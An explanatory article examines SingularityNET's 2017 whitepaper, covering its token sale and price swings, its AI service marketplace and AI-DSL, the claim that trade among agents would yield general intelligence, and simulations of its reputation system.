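# SingularityNET's 2017 whitepaper and its plan for a decentralized economy of AI agents

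## The 2017 whitepaper, its token and the token sale

SingularityNET is an online marketplace for artificial intelligence (AI). Developers offer programs that do specific tasks, such as translating text or recognizing speech, and customers pay for each use in a cryptocurrency. The customer may be a person, a company or another AI program. The founders hoped that large numbers of programs buying one another's services would eventually form an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to handle the full range of cognitive tasks.

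*SingularityNET: A decentralized, open market and inter-network for AIs*, dated 16 November 2017, sets out the plan. It is a whitepaper, the document in which a cryptocurrency project explains its technology and finances to prospective buyers. Ben Goertzel, Simone Giacomelli, David Hanson, Cassio Pennachin and Marco Argentieri wrote it. In *SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis*, an assessment for investors, Davids, Jedd and Tartakovsky (2017) listed Goertzel as chief executive and chief scientist, Hanson as chairman and head of robotics, and Pennachin as chief technology officer. SingularityNET published a separate document, *Whitepaper 2.0*, in February 2019.

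Three organizations were behind the project, according to Built on Cardano's directory entry *singularity net*. Goertzel chaired the OpenCog Foundation, which develops an open-source AI framework. He was also chief scientist for two years at Hanson Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, the best known being Sophia. Vulpem, Giacomelli's firm, supplied the blockchain engineering. Together the three formed the SingularityNET Foundation, which builds and manages the network. In late November 2017, weeks before the public sale, the founders were still preparing the Foundation's legal registration.

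That last detail comes from singnet (2017), *SingularityNETのWhite Paperを読み解く*, a Japanese slide deck that explains the whitepaper point by point and was published thirteen days after it. The deck also describes the problem the founders wanted to solve. A few large companies held most of the data and trained models, while most other businesses wanted AI but could not hire the engineers to build it. There was plenty of free code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but companies without programmers could not use it, and the people who wrote it had no easy way to find customers or earn money from it. singnet compared the proposed solution to Uber and Airbnb, which had turned private drivers and homeowners into sellers.

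Even the AI tools that were available did not work together. "AI is currently very fragmented and narrowly trained," Giacomelli said in Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences* (2017). Goertzel was mainly interested in this problem, because he expected the next large advance in AI to come from joining narrow programs into systems with general abilities.

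### What the token was for

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, so that no single party controls it. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that automatically carries out an agreement, such as a payment. Under SingularityNET's plan, as described by The Innovator (2017), AI programs would use smart contracts to exchange work, agree on its value and pay each other in tokens. A token is a unit of value that a smart contract creates and tracks, and that people can hold, send and trade. In a token sale, also called an initial coin offering or ICO, a project sells newly made tokens to the public, usually before its product exists, and uses the proceeds to build it. SingularityNET chose to start on Ethereum, a blockchain where anyone can run smart contracts and issue tokens, and whose own currency is ether.

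The founders named their token AGI, after artificial general intelligence. According to singnet's summary of the design, AI programs would use AGI tokens to pay each other for computing power, datasets and the services of trained models. Token holders would also get votes, with more going to larger holders, though a holder's standing in the network counted too. The network would also reward programs with tokens if voters had judged their work good for people.

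Goertzel showed Bitcoin Magazine parts of a draft of the whitepaper that gave two reasons for using a cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency and blockchain would let AI programs "exchange work and subcontract with a high degree of flexibility", and would let developers offer small AI services to any customer through simple software interfaces. If one program does a job for another worth a fraction of a cent, and their owners are strangers in different countries, an invoice or a card payment costs more than the job. A smart contract can settle the debt without a bank or negotiation.

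But these reasons only support using some cryptocurrency, and programs on Ethereum could already pay each other automatically in ether. The case for a new token has to rest on its other functions. A network cannot create ether to reward good work, but it can set aside a share of a currency it creates itself. Votes that come with a project's own token go to people who chose to buy into that project. Raising money was another reason for a new token. Goertzel told the magazine that the sale would let the project "start with a bang" and that having money in reserve would help it compete with Google and Facebook.

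The design also encouraged programs to barter AI services instead of paying in tokens. A translation program, for example, might exchange translations for speech recognition. According to singnet, this was meant to encourage a web of exchange among the programs. Barter works only when each side wants what the other offers, and people ordinarily use money to avoid this limitation. It is also slightly against the interests of token buyers, because a swap doesn't require AGI tokens.

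### The sale of December 2017

The founders fixed the supply at one billion tokens. Davids and colleagues gave the split before the sale: 500 million for buyers, 200 million for a reward pool, 180 million for the founders, 80 million for the Foundation and 40 million for bounties to people who supported the campaign. CoinMarketCap's *SingularityNET price* gives the same percentages but describes the reward pool as incentives for early developers and partners, and the last 4% as security bounties. The founders' tokens and the reward pool were to be released gradually, which left 62% of the supply free to trade at the start.

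The team had the robot Sophia, billed as Chief Humanoid, announce the sale at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon. Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017) gave the opening date as 8 December. Registrations far exceeded the target, and when nearly 10,000 people had pledged more than $150 million, the company moved the sale to the second half of the month, according to VentureBeat's *SingularityNET talks collaborative AI as its token sale hits 400% oversubscription*.

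The press release of 22 December, which FinSMEs' *SingularityNET Raises $36 Million in 60 Seconds to Build Next Generation AI* (2017) carried in full, says the tokens sold out in under a minute. The SingularityNET Team's email, reposted as *Singularity TGE Sells Out In 66 secs* (2017), gives a slightly different and more exact account. On 21 December the company opened a limited sale in which nobody could spend more than 5 ether. It ran for 24 hours, and thousands of people bought tokens. On 22 December the company lifted the individual limit, and the remaining tokens sold out in 66 seconds. Neither text states how many tokens were left for the second day.

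Both texts give the sum as $36 million, which was also the hard cap, the most the company had said it would accept. Some accounts give $33 million. Buyers paid in ether, so the dollar value depended on the exchange rate used, which may explain the difference. The company's own figure is the better one to use.

The press release also emphasized $361 million in demand from more than 20,000 registrants. That figure may overstate demand, because it totals what people on a waiting list said they wanted to buy, and anyone who expects to receive only part of a request has a reason to ask for more. Identity and anti-money-laundering checks then cut the pool to 5,000, and according to the email, a little over 4,000 people actually participated. On those numbers, the average purchase was at most about $9,000.

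Whether these people were buying a means of payment or an investment mattered legally as well as economically. American courts apply the Howey test, which treats something as a security, subject to securities law, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Davids and colleagues applied the test in an article for investors and thought it unlikely that the AGI token would count as a security.

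### The price of a 100-token service

Half a billion tokens sold for $36 million, an average of 7.2 cents each. The half billion included private deals as well as the public sale, and prices may have differed between the two.

The price rose very quickly after that. Coinlive, a price tracker, puts the peak at $1.86 on 20 January 2018, four weeks after the sale. CoinGecko's *SingularityNET AGIX Price* instead lists the token's highest price ever as $1.46, in March 2024. If its records go back to January 2018, the earlier peak cannot have been higher than $1.46. Both sources put the low at about three quarters of a cent, on 13 March 2020.

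A developer might post a price of 100 tokens for labeling a batch of photographs but pay for servers and electricity in dollars.

| Date | Price of one token | Cost of the service at 100 tokens | Tokens needed to charge $7.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 (average sale price) | $0.072 | $7.20 | 100 |
| 20 January 2018 (Coinlive) | $1.86 | $186 | 3.9 |
| 13 March 2020 (Coinlive) | $0.0075 | $0.75 | 960 |
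| June 2026 (CoinGecko) | $0.082 | $8.20 | 88 |

Within a month the same work would have become about 26 times as expensive, or up to 20 times on CoinGecko's figures. Two years later the developer would have earned 75 cents for it. The January case is hypothetical, since the founders planned the first full release for December 2018 and there was little to buy before then. But it shows how hard it is to quote prices in such a currency.

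A developer can keep the dollar price of each job steady by changing the number of tokens charged, as in the last column. But customers who bought tokens in advance to pay for a year of jobs, and developers who have earned tokens but not yet sold them, are still exposed to changes in the token's price. A customer who expects that price to double next month also has good reason to keep the token rather than spend it on photographs.

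Some holders treated it this way. CoinGape's *Whale Dumps This Top Token In Millions To Binance* describes one early buyer who collected about 12.4 million tokens on the exchange Binance between October 2018 and April 2020, on top of 4.4 million from early 2018. The buyer locked up the tokens to earn more and later sent 11.8 million, then worth $4.8 million, back to Binance, probably to sell. Nothing in that history involves buying an AI service, though one buyer's behavior proves little about other holders.

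To deal with price swings, the whitepaper proposed derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. According to singnet, the code of the smart contract for trading AGI tokens would be public, so anyone could build on it to make a derivative with smaller price swings than the token. A group of users who need to predict their revenue and bills, such as companies that buy or sell AI services often and in bulk, could then settle their accounts in the derivative.

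Such a derivative could be a claim on a fixed sum, for instance $7.20, payable in however many tokens that sum buys on the day. This would move the price risk from the customer and the developer to whoever is willing to carry it, and that party will want a fee or a large reserve. An issuer who sold the claim in December 2017 and kept 100 tokens to back it would have made a large profit in January 2018, but would have owed 960 tokens in March 2020. The hard part is finding someone to take this risk on a new token with few traders.

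### From AGI to AGIX to FET

A new version, AGIX, replaced the original token in 2021. CoinDesk dates the original's launch to 21 December 2017, the first day of the public sale, and now lists it as inactive, with a migration notice dated 15 May 2021. AGIX has a maximum supply of two billion, twice that of the original, so the 500 million tokens set aside for buyers in 2017 would make up a quarter of the new maximum, down from half.

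AGIX runs on the Cardano blockchain as well as on Ethereum. In 2017, singnet had already noted that the founders would consider moving to a platform that could handle more traffic than Ethereum.

In 2024, after a vote of token holders, SingularityNET joined Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. The three agreed to merge their tokens at fixed rates. They planned to call the common token ASI, but AGIX holders received Fetch.ai's existing token, FET, at a rate of 0.433350 FET per AGIX. The Grid's *SingularityNET* dates the change to July 2024. Ocean Protocol left the alliance in October 2025, and Invezz's *SingularityNET (AGIX)* lists headlines from that month about legal action and accusations of misconduct.

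Not every holder converted their AGIX. In June 2026 CoinGecko still listed about 243 million AGIX in circulation at roughly 8 cents each, close to the average price of 2017, but the day's sales across all exchanges came to only about $3,200. With so few trades, quoted prices mean little. In late 2026 CoinMarketCap showed AGIX at 59 cents, with a total market value of $719 million, on a day when it recorded no trades.

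## AI agents trading services, and the claim that their network could become generally intelligent

In the 2017 whitepaper, an agent is any AI program that joins the network to offer or request services. It can be a complete application or a single narrow function, such as finding faces in photographs.

### A transaction as designed

According to the SingularityNET whitepaper, a new agent first hears from one or more root nodes, the network's entry points. They send it a list of the other agents, a copy of the blockchain so far, and smart contracts with instructions for using them. The agent must then publish an advertisement stating what it does, how it charges, and what forms of data it accepts and returns. A translation agent, for example, might accept Spanish text, return English text and charge by the thousand words.

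The advertisement goes into the registry, a list that a smart contract maintains so that people and other agents can find services. Agents describe themselves using a shared set of categories, called an ontology. Without shared categories, a program searching for "translation" could miss a service listed as "language conversion". After using a service, agents report whether the seller still exists and provides what it advertised, which keeps the registry up to date.

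By default, an agent looking for a partner would choose one partly at random, with better odds for agents with higher ratings. One advantage is that newcomers would sometimes get work and so have a chance to earn a rating. Human users could replace the selection code with their own, for instance to always take the cheapest offer. If most users always took the cheapest offer, newcomers would have to compete on price alone.

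According to the documentation SingularityNET published with its early code, the buyer and seller next negotiate, then sign a description of the service that neither can change afterwards. A separate job description adds the details of the order, such as file locations and data formats. The seller does the work, and a smart contract makes the payment.

The same documentation gives the example of an agent that summarizes documents for companies. The customer supplies the documents, a glossary, and pictures of people and objects to look for. The agent summarizes the text and puts together the final product itself, but it hires other agents to summarize video, recognize faces, find the people and things named in the glossary, and work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. Before it takes the job, it can check that these agents can do their parts. If some of the documents were in Spanish,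 it could also hire a translator.

The table shows how such an agent might divide a payment of 100 tokens. The prices are invented for illustration.

| Agent | Work | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Video summarizer | Describes the video clips | 25 |
| Translator | Translates the Spanish documents | 15 |
| Face recognizer | Identifies people in the pictures | 10 |
| Entity extractor | Finds glossary items in text and images | 10 |
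| Word-sense service | Resolves ambiguous words | 5 |
| Document summarizer | Summarizes the text and assembles the result | 35 |

The customer deals with one seller and doesn't need to know about the other five. The document summarizer's owner has a reason to look for good, cheap subcontractors, because a video summarizer that charged 15 tokens would raise the owner's share to 45. The owner also carries the risk, since if the only available video summarizer charged 65 tokens, the job would cost 105 and lose money.

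### The working platform

SingularityNET launched a beta version on Ethereum on 28 February 2019, The Sociable reported. FF News' *SingularityNET launches BETA version of its pioneering AI marketplace* lists the services announced for it: gene annotation, image and emotion recognition, object detection and speech recognition. These were separate tools, but the founders had planned something more integrated for the full release in December 2018, including a program that would learn languages automatically by combining speech recognition, a neural network for resolving ambiguity and a rule-based grammar parser.

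The main parts of the design existed as working software. According to the SingularityNET contract code, developers listed their services in a registry on the blockchain, which customers could search by organization, service name or tag. But parts of the platform were centralized. According to Built on Cardano, the company used a centralized copy of the registry because querying Ethereum was slow and expensive. The marketplace website, where people found and paid for services, showed only pre-approved ones.

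Developers ran their AI on their own servers, alongside a small program called a daemon. According to the project's now-retired wiki, the daemon checked payments and passed customers' requests to the service. Developers could therefore sell through the network without writing blockchain code.

Customers deposited tokens in an escrow contract and paid through payment channels, so each request didn't need its own blockchain transaction. Suppose a customer deposits 100 tokens to use a speech recognition service that charges one token per recording. With each recording, the customer signs a message stating the new total owed, first one token, then two, then three. The developer can submit the latest message to the blockchain and collect the whole amount at once, so a hundred recordings need only a few transactions.

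The escrow contract releases payment only on delivery, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field. But the contract can't check whether the delivered answer is right. Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, pointed out that the blockchain secures only the payment, while the AI runs on someone else's machine, where the customer can't observe it. To verify a result, the customer may have to repeat the computation, which removes the reason for buying it. Payment channels limit the loss, since a customer who recognizes a bad answer can stop paying after the first one.

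A second beta followed in September 2019. It added free trials and made it easier for programmers to call services from their own software. The company planned to accept PayPal later that year. The announcement, published in the Bitcoin Street Journal as *SingularityNET releases V2 Beta of decentralized AI marketplace*, named one popular service, a text generator that wrote tweets in the style of Donald Trump.

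Mafrur described adoption of SingularityNET as gradual but growing, with uses in medical research, translation, robotics and finance, but called transaction volumes and usage "modest" for both SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, without giving figures. Mafrur also found that many of the services and datasets on the two platforms differed little from ones available elsewhere, sometimes for free. Customers had little reason to come without distinctive services, and the lack of customers gave developers little reason to list them. Beyond the free trials, customers paying in tokens also had to set up a digital wallet and buy the tokens first.

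These problems were common among the leading AI-token projects that Mafrur reviewed. Most ran their AI off the blockchain, and many copied the business of a centralized AI company and added a token for payments and voting. Cortex, one of the few projects to run AI models inside smart contracts, had found few users.

In the *Decentralization Blueprint*, written around 2024, the Supervisory Council, a body elected by token holders, said that SingularityNET's marketplace was hard to use, had no formal help process and depended on a small central team. Some projects funded by Deep Funding, SingularityNET's grant program, never listed a service there. Many of the funded developers used none of SingularityNET's tools and took their projects elsewhere after delivering them. This is strong evidence of weak demand for the platform, because these developers already knew about it and had received money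 from a program meant to supply it with AI tools.

### Could the agents find one another?

Mafrur wrote that SingularityNET let AI services call and pay one another. This only requires a programmer to write the call into the software. The developer of the document summarizer could choose a video service on the website, read its instructions and connect the two. Under the whitepaper's more ambitious plan, agents would find suitable partners themselves and form a new team whenever the task changed.

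To combine services automatically, a program needs to know much more about each one than its name and price. Two services may both accept "text", but one may need single sentences and the other whole documents. SingularityNET tried to solve this with the AI-DSL (AI Domain Specific Language), a formal language in which services could describe their properties and requirements. It began work on the language in late 2020 with IOG, the company behind Cardano, according to IOG's *The critical role of AI-blockchain synergy in humanity's future*. A user would write a precise description of the result they wanted, and software would find services that could produce it, check that they were compatible and connect them.

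The researchers worked in Idris, a programming language that lets a programmer state a property of a program and have the computer check a proof of it. The project's page, *ai-dsl*, describes two phases. By May 2021, the team had expressed simple facts about services, such as their cost and performance, and tested the approach on services that did basic arithmetic. By October 2022, it had written three standard machine learning methods in Idris and proved a mathematical property of each. It had also explored program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which would be needed to assemble services automatically.

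In a funding request from the same period, Project Catalyst's *An AI Domain Specific Language*, SingularityNET researchers were still proposing to create the ability for services to discover and connect to each other. They asked Cardano's grant program to support a first realistic test, with a budget of about $80,000. They wanted to assemble a fake news detector from existing services and launch it to the public in late 2022.

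The AI-DSL project page still describes the work as "mostly exploratory" and lists no released version. *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also describes the AI-DSL as work in progress. The marketplace had software for agents to pay each other years before it had a general way for them to choose each other, so people still had to arrange the exchanges.

Other companies faced the same problem. *Beyond the Sum* (2025), a paper on markets for AI agents, still listed basic ways for machines to find and use one another's services as something developers needed to build. By 2026, several such systems were running. Many use x402, a payment protocol for the web. An agent requests a service and receives a list of prices and accepted currencies. Its wallet signs a payment, and the agent resends the request with the payment attached. Circle's *Agent Marketplace*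 offers more than 600 services this way. Customers pay in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, which avoids the price swings that made AGI tokens awkward for quoting prices. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard that adds registries meant to help agents from different organizations find and trust one another.

These systems have far more recorded activity than any reported for SingularityNET. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 registered agent identities across 26 blockchains. It also counted 11.64 million x402 payments, most of them small, in 30 days on a single blockchain, Base.

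The number of listed services can exaggerate the size of a market. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) examined a catalog run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and found 25,163 services that accepted payment on Base. These services used only 811 payment addresses, an average of 31 services per address. Of the 259 services that offered one payment method, 185 shared a single address that had never received a payment. A payment also doesn't show whether an agent chose the service or a programmer chose it in advance.

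### From a market to a general intelligence

SingularityNET's founders expected general intelligence to emerge from trade among narrow AI programs without anyone designing it. Such trade could be useful even if it produced nothing like a mind. The founders' argument starts with specialized agents that buy one another's services. Combinations of agents that do valuable work would earn more, so their owners would keep using them and other agents would build on them. Over time the combinations would grow larger and more varied, until the network could do things that none of its parts can do.

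Goertzel called the network a "society of minds", as The Sociable reported at the beta launch. The phrase recalls *The Society of Mind*, the 1986 book in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that a mind consists of many simple processes, none intelligent on its own. SingularityNET added money and competing owners to this idea. Goertzel described the platform as a "primordial digital ooze out of which intelligence can evolve".

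The argument also draws on Goertzel's earlier idea of cognitive synergy. His AI framework, OpenCog, combines several kinds of reasoning and learning. Cognitive synergy is the hypothesis that these methods can help one another so much that the whole system becomes more capable than the sum of its parts. For instance, when a logical reasoning program can't find an answer, a program that learns patterns from images might suggest one, and the reasoning program might rule out a pattern that makes no sense.

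#### Does payment favor general ability?

When a system of many programs succeeds, it is hard to know which of them deserve the credit, which AI researchers call the credit assignment problem. TubeGraph's computer-generated summary of an interview on *The Jim Rutt Show* reports that Goertzel saw payments between agents as crucial for solving it. For example, the document summarizer can keep hiring the same subcontractors as long as its customers keep coming back, and if they leave, it can replace one subcontractor at a time and see whether business improves.

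But prices are only a rough guide to how much each service contributed, because they also depend on how easily the buyer could replace it. The word-sense service might turn a badly wrong summary into an excellent one and still earn only 5 of the 100 tokens, because many other programs can do the same work.

A bigger difficulty is that customers pay for particular jobs. Someone who needs photographs labeled won't pay extra for a seller that can also translate Spanish and prove theorems. General ability earns more only if customers often bring unfamiliar jobs and a flexible team can do them for less than a specialist. Even then, the most successful seller could be a single program rather than a network. If one program could do all six jobs in the table for 50 tokens, customers would have little reason to pay a team 100.

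Selection also requires new combinations of agents. In the whitepaper's design, agents would have created some by choosing partners partly at random, which would occasionally have led them to try unfamiliar ones. On the marketplace, people chose and connected the services, so new combinations appeared only as fast as people made them. The disappointing results are therefore stronger evidence against the platform than against the theory, which needed large numbers of agents to form teams on their own.

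#### Can separate services share enough knowledge?

The idea of cognitive synergy fits poorly with a marketplace. According to singnet's summary, OpenCog's developers argued that different algorithms had to work closely together within a single architecture, influencing one another as they ran, whereas services in a market usually exchange only finished results.

Suppose the video summarizer reports that "a man addresses the meeting", while the text in the same file identifies him as the company's new finance director. In a closely connected system, the text could help the video program interpret the scene as it worked. In the marketplace, the document summarizer would have to detect the connection and pay for another run, and the video service would need to accept hints as input. The video service's owner also has a commercial reason to keep its inner workings private, since a competitor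 could copy them.

singnet raised a related question in 2017. OpenCog's designers had to decide how its parts should fit together. Would SingularityNET's agents arrive at a good arrangement on their own, simply by hiring one another? singnet compared this to the spontaneous order that appears in some complex systems, but left it as a question. Evolution did produce brains without a designer, though it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of failures.

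According to TubeGraph's summary, Goertzel answered that even loosely connected agents could produce this kind of synergy. UX Magazine's *Decentralized AI Is the Future* reports that Goertzel also expects open networks to learn to coordinate different agents faster than closed ones, because open networks expose more failures early. That is a practical reason to experiment in the open, but it doesn't explain how services that exchange only finished results would come to share knowledge.

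### OpenCog Hyperon and ASI:Chain

Goertzel's later work on OpenCog Hyperon, a rebuilt version of OpenCog, gives a more concrete answer. Hyperon's programs use a programming language called MeTTa and share the Atomspace, a network of linked facts and procedures that all of them can read and change. This provides the close connection that cognitive synergy requires.

*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes how Hyperon could run on SingularityNET. Each local Atomspace could act as an agent on the network and exchange secure messages with other agents. The plan for 2024 was to start by hosting subject-specific knowledge stores across many computers. As Hyperon matured, other AI services would become "plugins" it could use when needed. Most of the reasoning would then take place inside Hyperon, with the market supplying tools and computing power. This is a more plausible route to general intelligence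 than trade alone, but the intelligence would come mostly from Hyperon's design, and the market would play a much smaller part than it did in the whitepaper.

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance is also building its own blockchain, ASI:Chain. According to DL News, the project starts from the idea that a blockchain should directly support distributed intelligence. MeTTa will be the chain's main language for smart contracts. This revives part of the 2017 plan, which called for writing contracts as logical rules so that AI programs could reason about them and developers could prove that the contracts would not behave in unintended ways.

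The developers released an early version of Hyperon and a development network for ASI:Chain in November 2025. Goertzel told IT Brief UK that the new Atomspace and MeTTa were extremely fast and scalable, but that "there is still work to be done on the framework". Speed and scale matter because the programs in such a system constantly query the shared store. Evidence of general ability would have to come from the range of unfamiliar tasks the system could handle, not from its speed or scale.

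Meanwhile, AI became much more general through training single models on very large and varied datasets, without a market among specialized agents. The most general systems of late 2026 are large models from a few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One such model can translate, summarize documents and interpret images, which covers most of the jobs in the example above.

The same companies run their models as agents in large teams, so Goertzel was right that AI programs would divide up work and pass it to one another. But these agents are typically copies of models that already have broad abilities. They can explain a task to each other in ordinary language, so they don't need a special language like the AI-DSL to describe what they can do. Agents working for the same company also don't need to pay each other.

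## Reputation scores and rewards for beneficial work

SingularityNET's agents would belong to strangers, who might use invented names, so they couldn't rely on one another the way agents within one company can. A customer who buys a translation often can't read the other language well enough to judge it, and a dispute over a few cents isn't worth taking to court. Ratings from earlier customers help buyers decide which agents to trust.

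In singnet's summary of the 2017 plan, each agent would have several scores, including one for how trustworthy it had been, one for the rewards it had earned, and a "benefit rank" for how much it had contributed to human good. All three would affect an agent's chance of getting hired. Agents with a high benefit rank would also receive extra tokens and a vote on which kinds of AI deserved them, while those with a low rank would be penalized.

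Because so much depends on the scores, owners would have strong reasons to fake them. The simplest way is to open many accounts that praise one another, which is called a sockpuppet or Sybil attack.

### Weighted liquid rank

SingularityNET's defense against manipulated ratings was weighted liquid rank, a scoring method that gives a rating more weight when the rater has a good reputation and the transaction is large. *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2018) describes the design. An agent could have separate scores for quality and timeliness, and for different fields, so that a good stock predictor wouldn't automatically rank as a good painter. The researchers also hoped that reliable scores would help with the credit assignment problem, which is working out how much each agent contributed to a result.

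The team tested parts of the method on real data. On Steemit, a social network that runs on a blockchain, the reputation scores broadly matched what the team saw in members' histories, but a few members had very high scores and almost everyone else had zero. On Ethereum, payments varied so much in size that the team used the logarithms of the amounts instead.

For marketplaces, Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019), in *A Reputation System for Marketplaces*, simplified the design to one score per agent, between 0 and 1. The system updates the scores at regular intervals, for instance every day. It takes each rating a seller received in that period, multiplies it by the payment and by the rater's own previous score, and adds up the results:

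seller's total = sum of (rating × payment × rater's score)

Ratings run from 0 (unsatisfactory) to 1 (excellent). Suppose three buyers rate the same translation agent:

| Buyer | Buyer's score | Payment (tokens) | Rating | Added to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | 0.9 | 100 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Newcomer | 0.5 | 20 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Distrusted agent | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |

A plain average of the three ratings would be 0.83, even though the biggest customer was lukewarm. Here the total is 56, and the company supplies four fifths of it. The system then rescales all sellers' totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the lowest total is 0 and the highest is 80, this seller gets 56/80, or 0.7. Next, the system mixes that result with the seller's old score:

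new score = C × old score + (1 − C) × latest result

The parameter C, called conservatism, sets how slowly reputations change. With C at 0.5, the seller's score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 before a final rescaling of all scores. A seller with no ratings in a period gets a preset value as its latest result. If that value is 0, the seller's reputation declines while it goes unrated.

New agents start at a default score. A low default makes it hard for honest newcomers to win customers, but a high one also helps cheaters, because anyone with a ruined reputation can rejoin as a new agent.

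The 2018 formula also divided the total by the sum of the weights, giving a weighted average (0.55 in this example). The 2019 version leaves out that division, so its scores partly measure sales, and a mediocre service with large customers can outrank an excellent one with few.

Weighting ratings by payment makes fake praise expensive only if the cheater loses the money. Suppose the seller's owner secretly owns the distrusted agent in the table too, and that agent pays 1,000 tokens instead of 10. It would then add 100 to the total, more than the other two buyers combined. The owner would lose only the transaction fee, because the 1,000 tokens go to the owner's own seller.

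### Two simulations

Kolonin and colleagues tested the method on simulated markets of up to 1,000 agents over six months. Four fifths of the agents were honest and the rest were scammers. In the main runs, nine in ten agents were buyers, a ratio the team chose after studying 16 real online marketplaces. Scam buyers gave perfect ratings to scam sellers and made ten times as many purchases as honest buyers, but smaller ones. Honest buyers who used the scores chose at random among sellers with a score of at least 0.4. If a seller scammed them, they rated it 0 and never bought from that seller again.

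The researchers varied how large honest purchases were compared with fake ones. Honest purchases were on average 100 times as large in a "healthy" market, 20 times in a "semi-healthy" one and 10 times in an "unhealthy" one. The researchers' first goal, "security", was to protect honest buyers, and they measured it partly by the share of honest spending that went to scammers. Their second goal, "equity", was to give honest sellers the scores their work deserved. In the last column of the table, 1 means that the scores separated honest agents from scammers perfectly, and −1 would mean that they identified every honest agent as a scammer and every scammer as honest.

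| Market | Lost to scams without scores | Lost with plain ratings | Lost with payment-weighted ratings | Correlation with honesty, weighted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.22 |
| Semi-healthy | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.63 |
| Healthy | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1.00 |

Plain ratings didn't help in any market. Scammers posted so many perfect ratings that they ranked above honest sellers, with a correlation of −1.00. Weighted ratings also failed when they used the logarithms of payments, as in the Ethereum trial, because logarithms shrink large differences. On the researchers' scale, a payment of 100 tokens counts only about seven times as much as a payment of 1, too little to offset ten times as many fake purchases.

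Accurate reputation scores also reduce new evidence about scammers, because buyers who avoid scammers don't leave bad ratings for them. A few honest buyers therefore have to lose money before the rest can learn whom to avoid.

A few months later, Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019) used a more realistic market in *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces*. Products had different prices, honest sellers differed in quality, and scammers formed rings of about eight whose members praised one another. In the healthy market, the best overall settings cut losses from 0.06% to 0.04% of honest spending. No scammer scored above the cutoff, and within each product category, honest sellers' scores had a correlation of 0.92 with their quality.

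In the unhealthy market, the same settings raised buyers' losses slightly, from 0.06% without scores to 0.08%. Settings that let scores change quickly and started newcomers with low scores raised losses to 1.28%, about twenty times the level without scores, probably because fake sales pushed scammers up the rankings and honest buyers followed the rankings. The study called a market unhealthy if honest agents spent less than 75 times as much as scammers, so this could happen even where scammers did only a small share of the spending.

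In the healthy market, the scores ranked honest sellers more accurately when buyers used the whitepaper's partly random method of choosing partners than when they always bought from the top-rated seller, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.72. But the partly random method raised customers' average satisfaction by only 1%, compared with 11% for always buying from the top-rated seller. Each buyer therefore has a reason to choose the top-rated seller, even though the scores become less accurate for everyone when buyers do so.

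This second study couldn't test the "liquid" part of the method, which gives trusted raters more weight. Most agents only bought things, so nobody rated them, and the system had no basis for trusting one buyer over another. In the market the whitepaper described, agents such as the document summarizer would both buy and sell, so they would have scores. The results provide little evidence about whether a ring of scammers in that market could raise one another's weight as raters.

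Unlike simulated scammers, who follow a script, real ones can study the scoring rule and adapt, for example by making larger fake purchases until a healthy market becomes unhealthy. The simulated honest buyers also recognized every scam, but a real customer may give the highest rating to a fluent translation that is wrong.

A real seller can also do good work for months and then cheat. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) modeled this choice in *Tempting the Agent*. A good reputation brings future business, but also larger jobs, and so more money to steal at once. Cheating is profitable when the theft is worth more than the income the agent gives up plus the cost of starting again. A deposit that cheaters forfeit makes cheating less attractive, though it also makes honest work more expensive.

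Kolonin and colleagues deferred research on the effects of agents joining and leaving at realistic rates. Their preferred default scores for newcomers were 0.9 in the first study and 0.5 in the second. Both are above the 0.4 cutoff, so a cheater who opened a new account could have started winning customers again immediately.

### Paying for work that benefits society

Customer ratings don't measure how a service affects people other than the customer. For example, a company might give full marks to a program that writes spam. The whitepaper therefore proposed a separate process for judging benefit, in which agents above a certain benefit rank, the "benefit deciders", would vote on which kinds of AI counted as good. A general vote would then accept or reject their decision for the whole network.

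*Built on Cardano* gives a more detailed version but doesn't say which edition of the whitepaper it comes from. The network would reserve a share of its tokens for benefit tasks, such as research into curing diseases. Each month, voters would receive benefit votes to nominate and approve tasks. Any agent with a high enough rating could then earn reserved tokens by doing an approved task.

Benefit payments could work well for tasks that are easy to check. Suppose the owner of a translation agent can earn 30 tokens an hour translating advertisements, but only 10 translating leaflets for a free clinic. A benefit payment of 25 tokens an hour would make the leaflets the better-paid job. The market underpays this work because the patients who need it have little money, and voters can correct for that. A nurse who speaks both languages can check the translation.

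Disease research is much harder to reward. Voters can easily agree that a malaria drug would be good, but they approve a type of task rather than its results, so an agent could collect tokens for a thousand plausible molecules that don't work. Laboratory tests might take years and cost far more than the reward, and in the meantime the tokens would go to the agents with the most convincing output.

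The 2017 process was also circular, because agents needed a high benefit rank to vote on what was beneficial, and that vote determined which agents earned a high rank. The first agents to decide what was beneficial could favor services like their own, and only the general vote could stop them.

singnet wrote that the rewards and penalties would give agents an internal incentive to grow into AI that serves humanity. More precisely, they would give owners an incentive to offer approved services. Paying for clinic leaflets doesn't change what the translation program is built to do, and if the payments stop, its owner can go back to advertisements.

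### What SingularityNET put into use

According to Built on Cardano, customers could rate services on the marketplace, and developers with poor ratings could lose business and voting rights. The marketplace was already running by then, but Built on Cardano still described benefit tokens as a future plan. Later accounts of the network's ratings and grants do not mention benefit payments.

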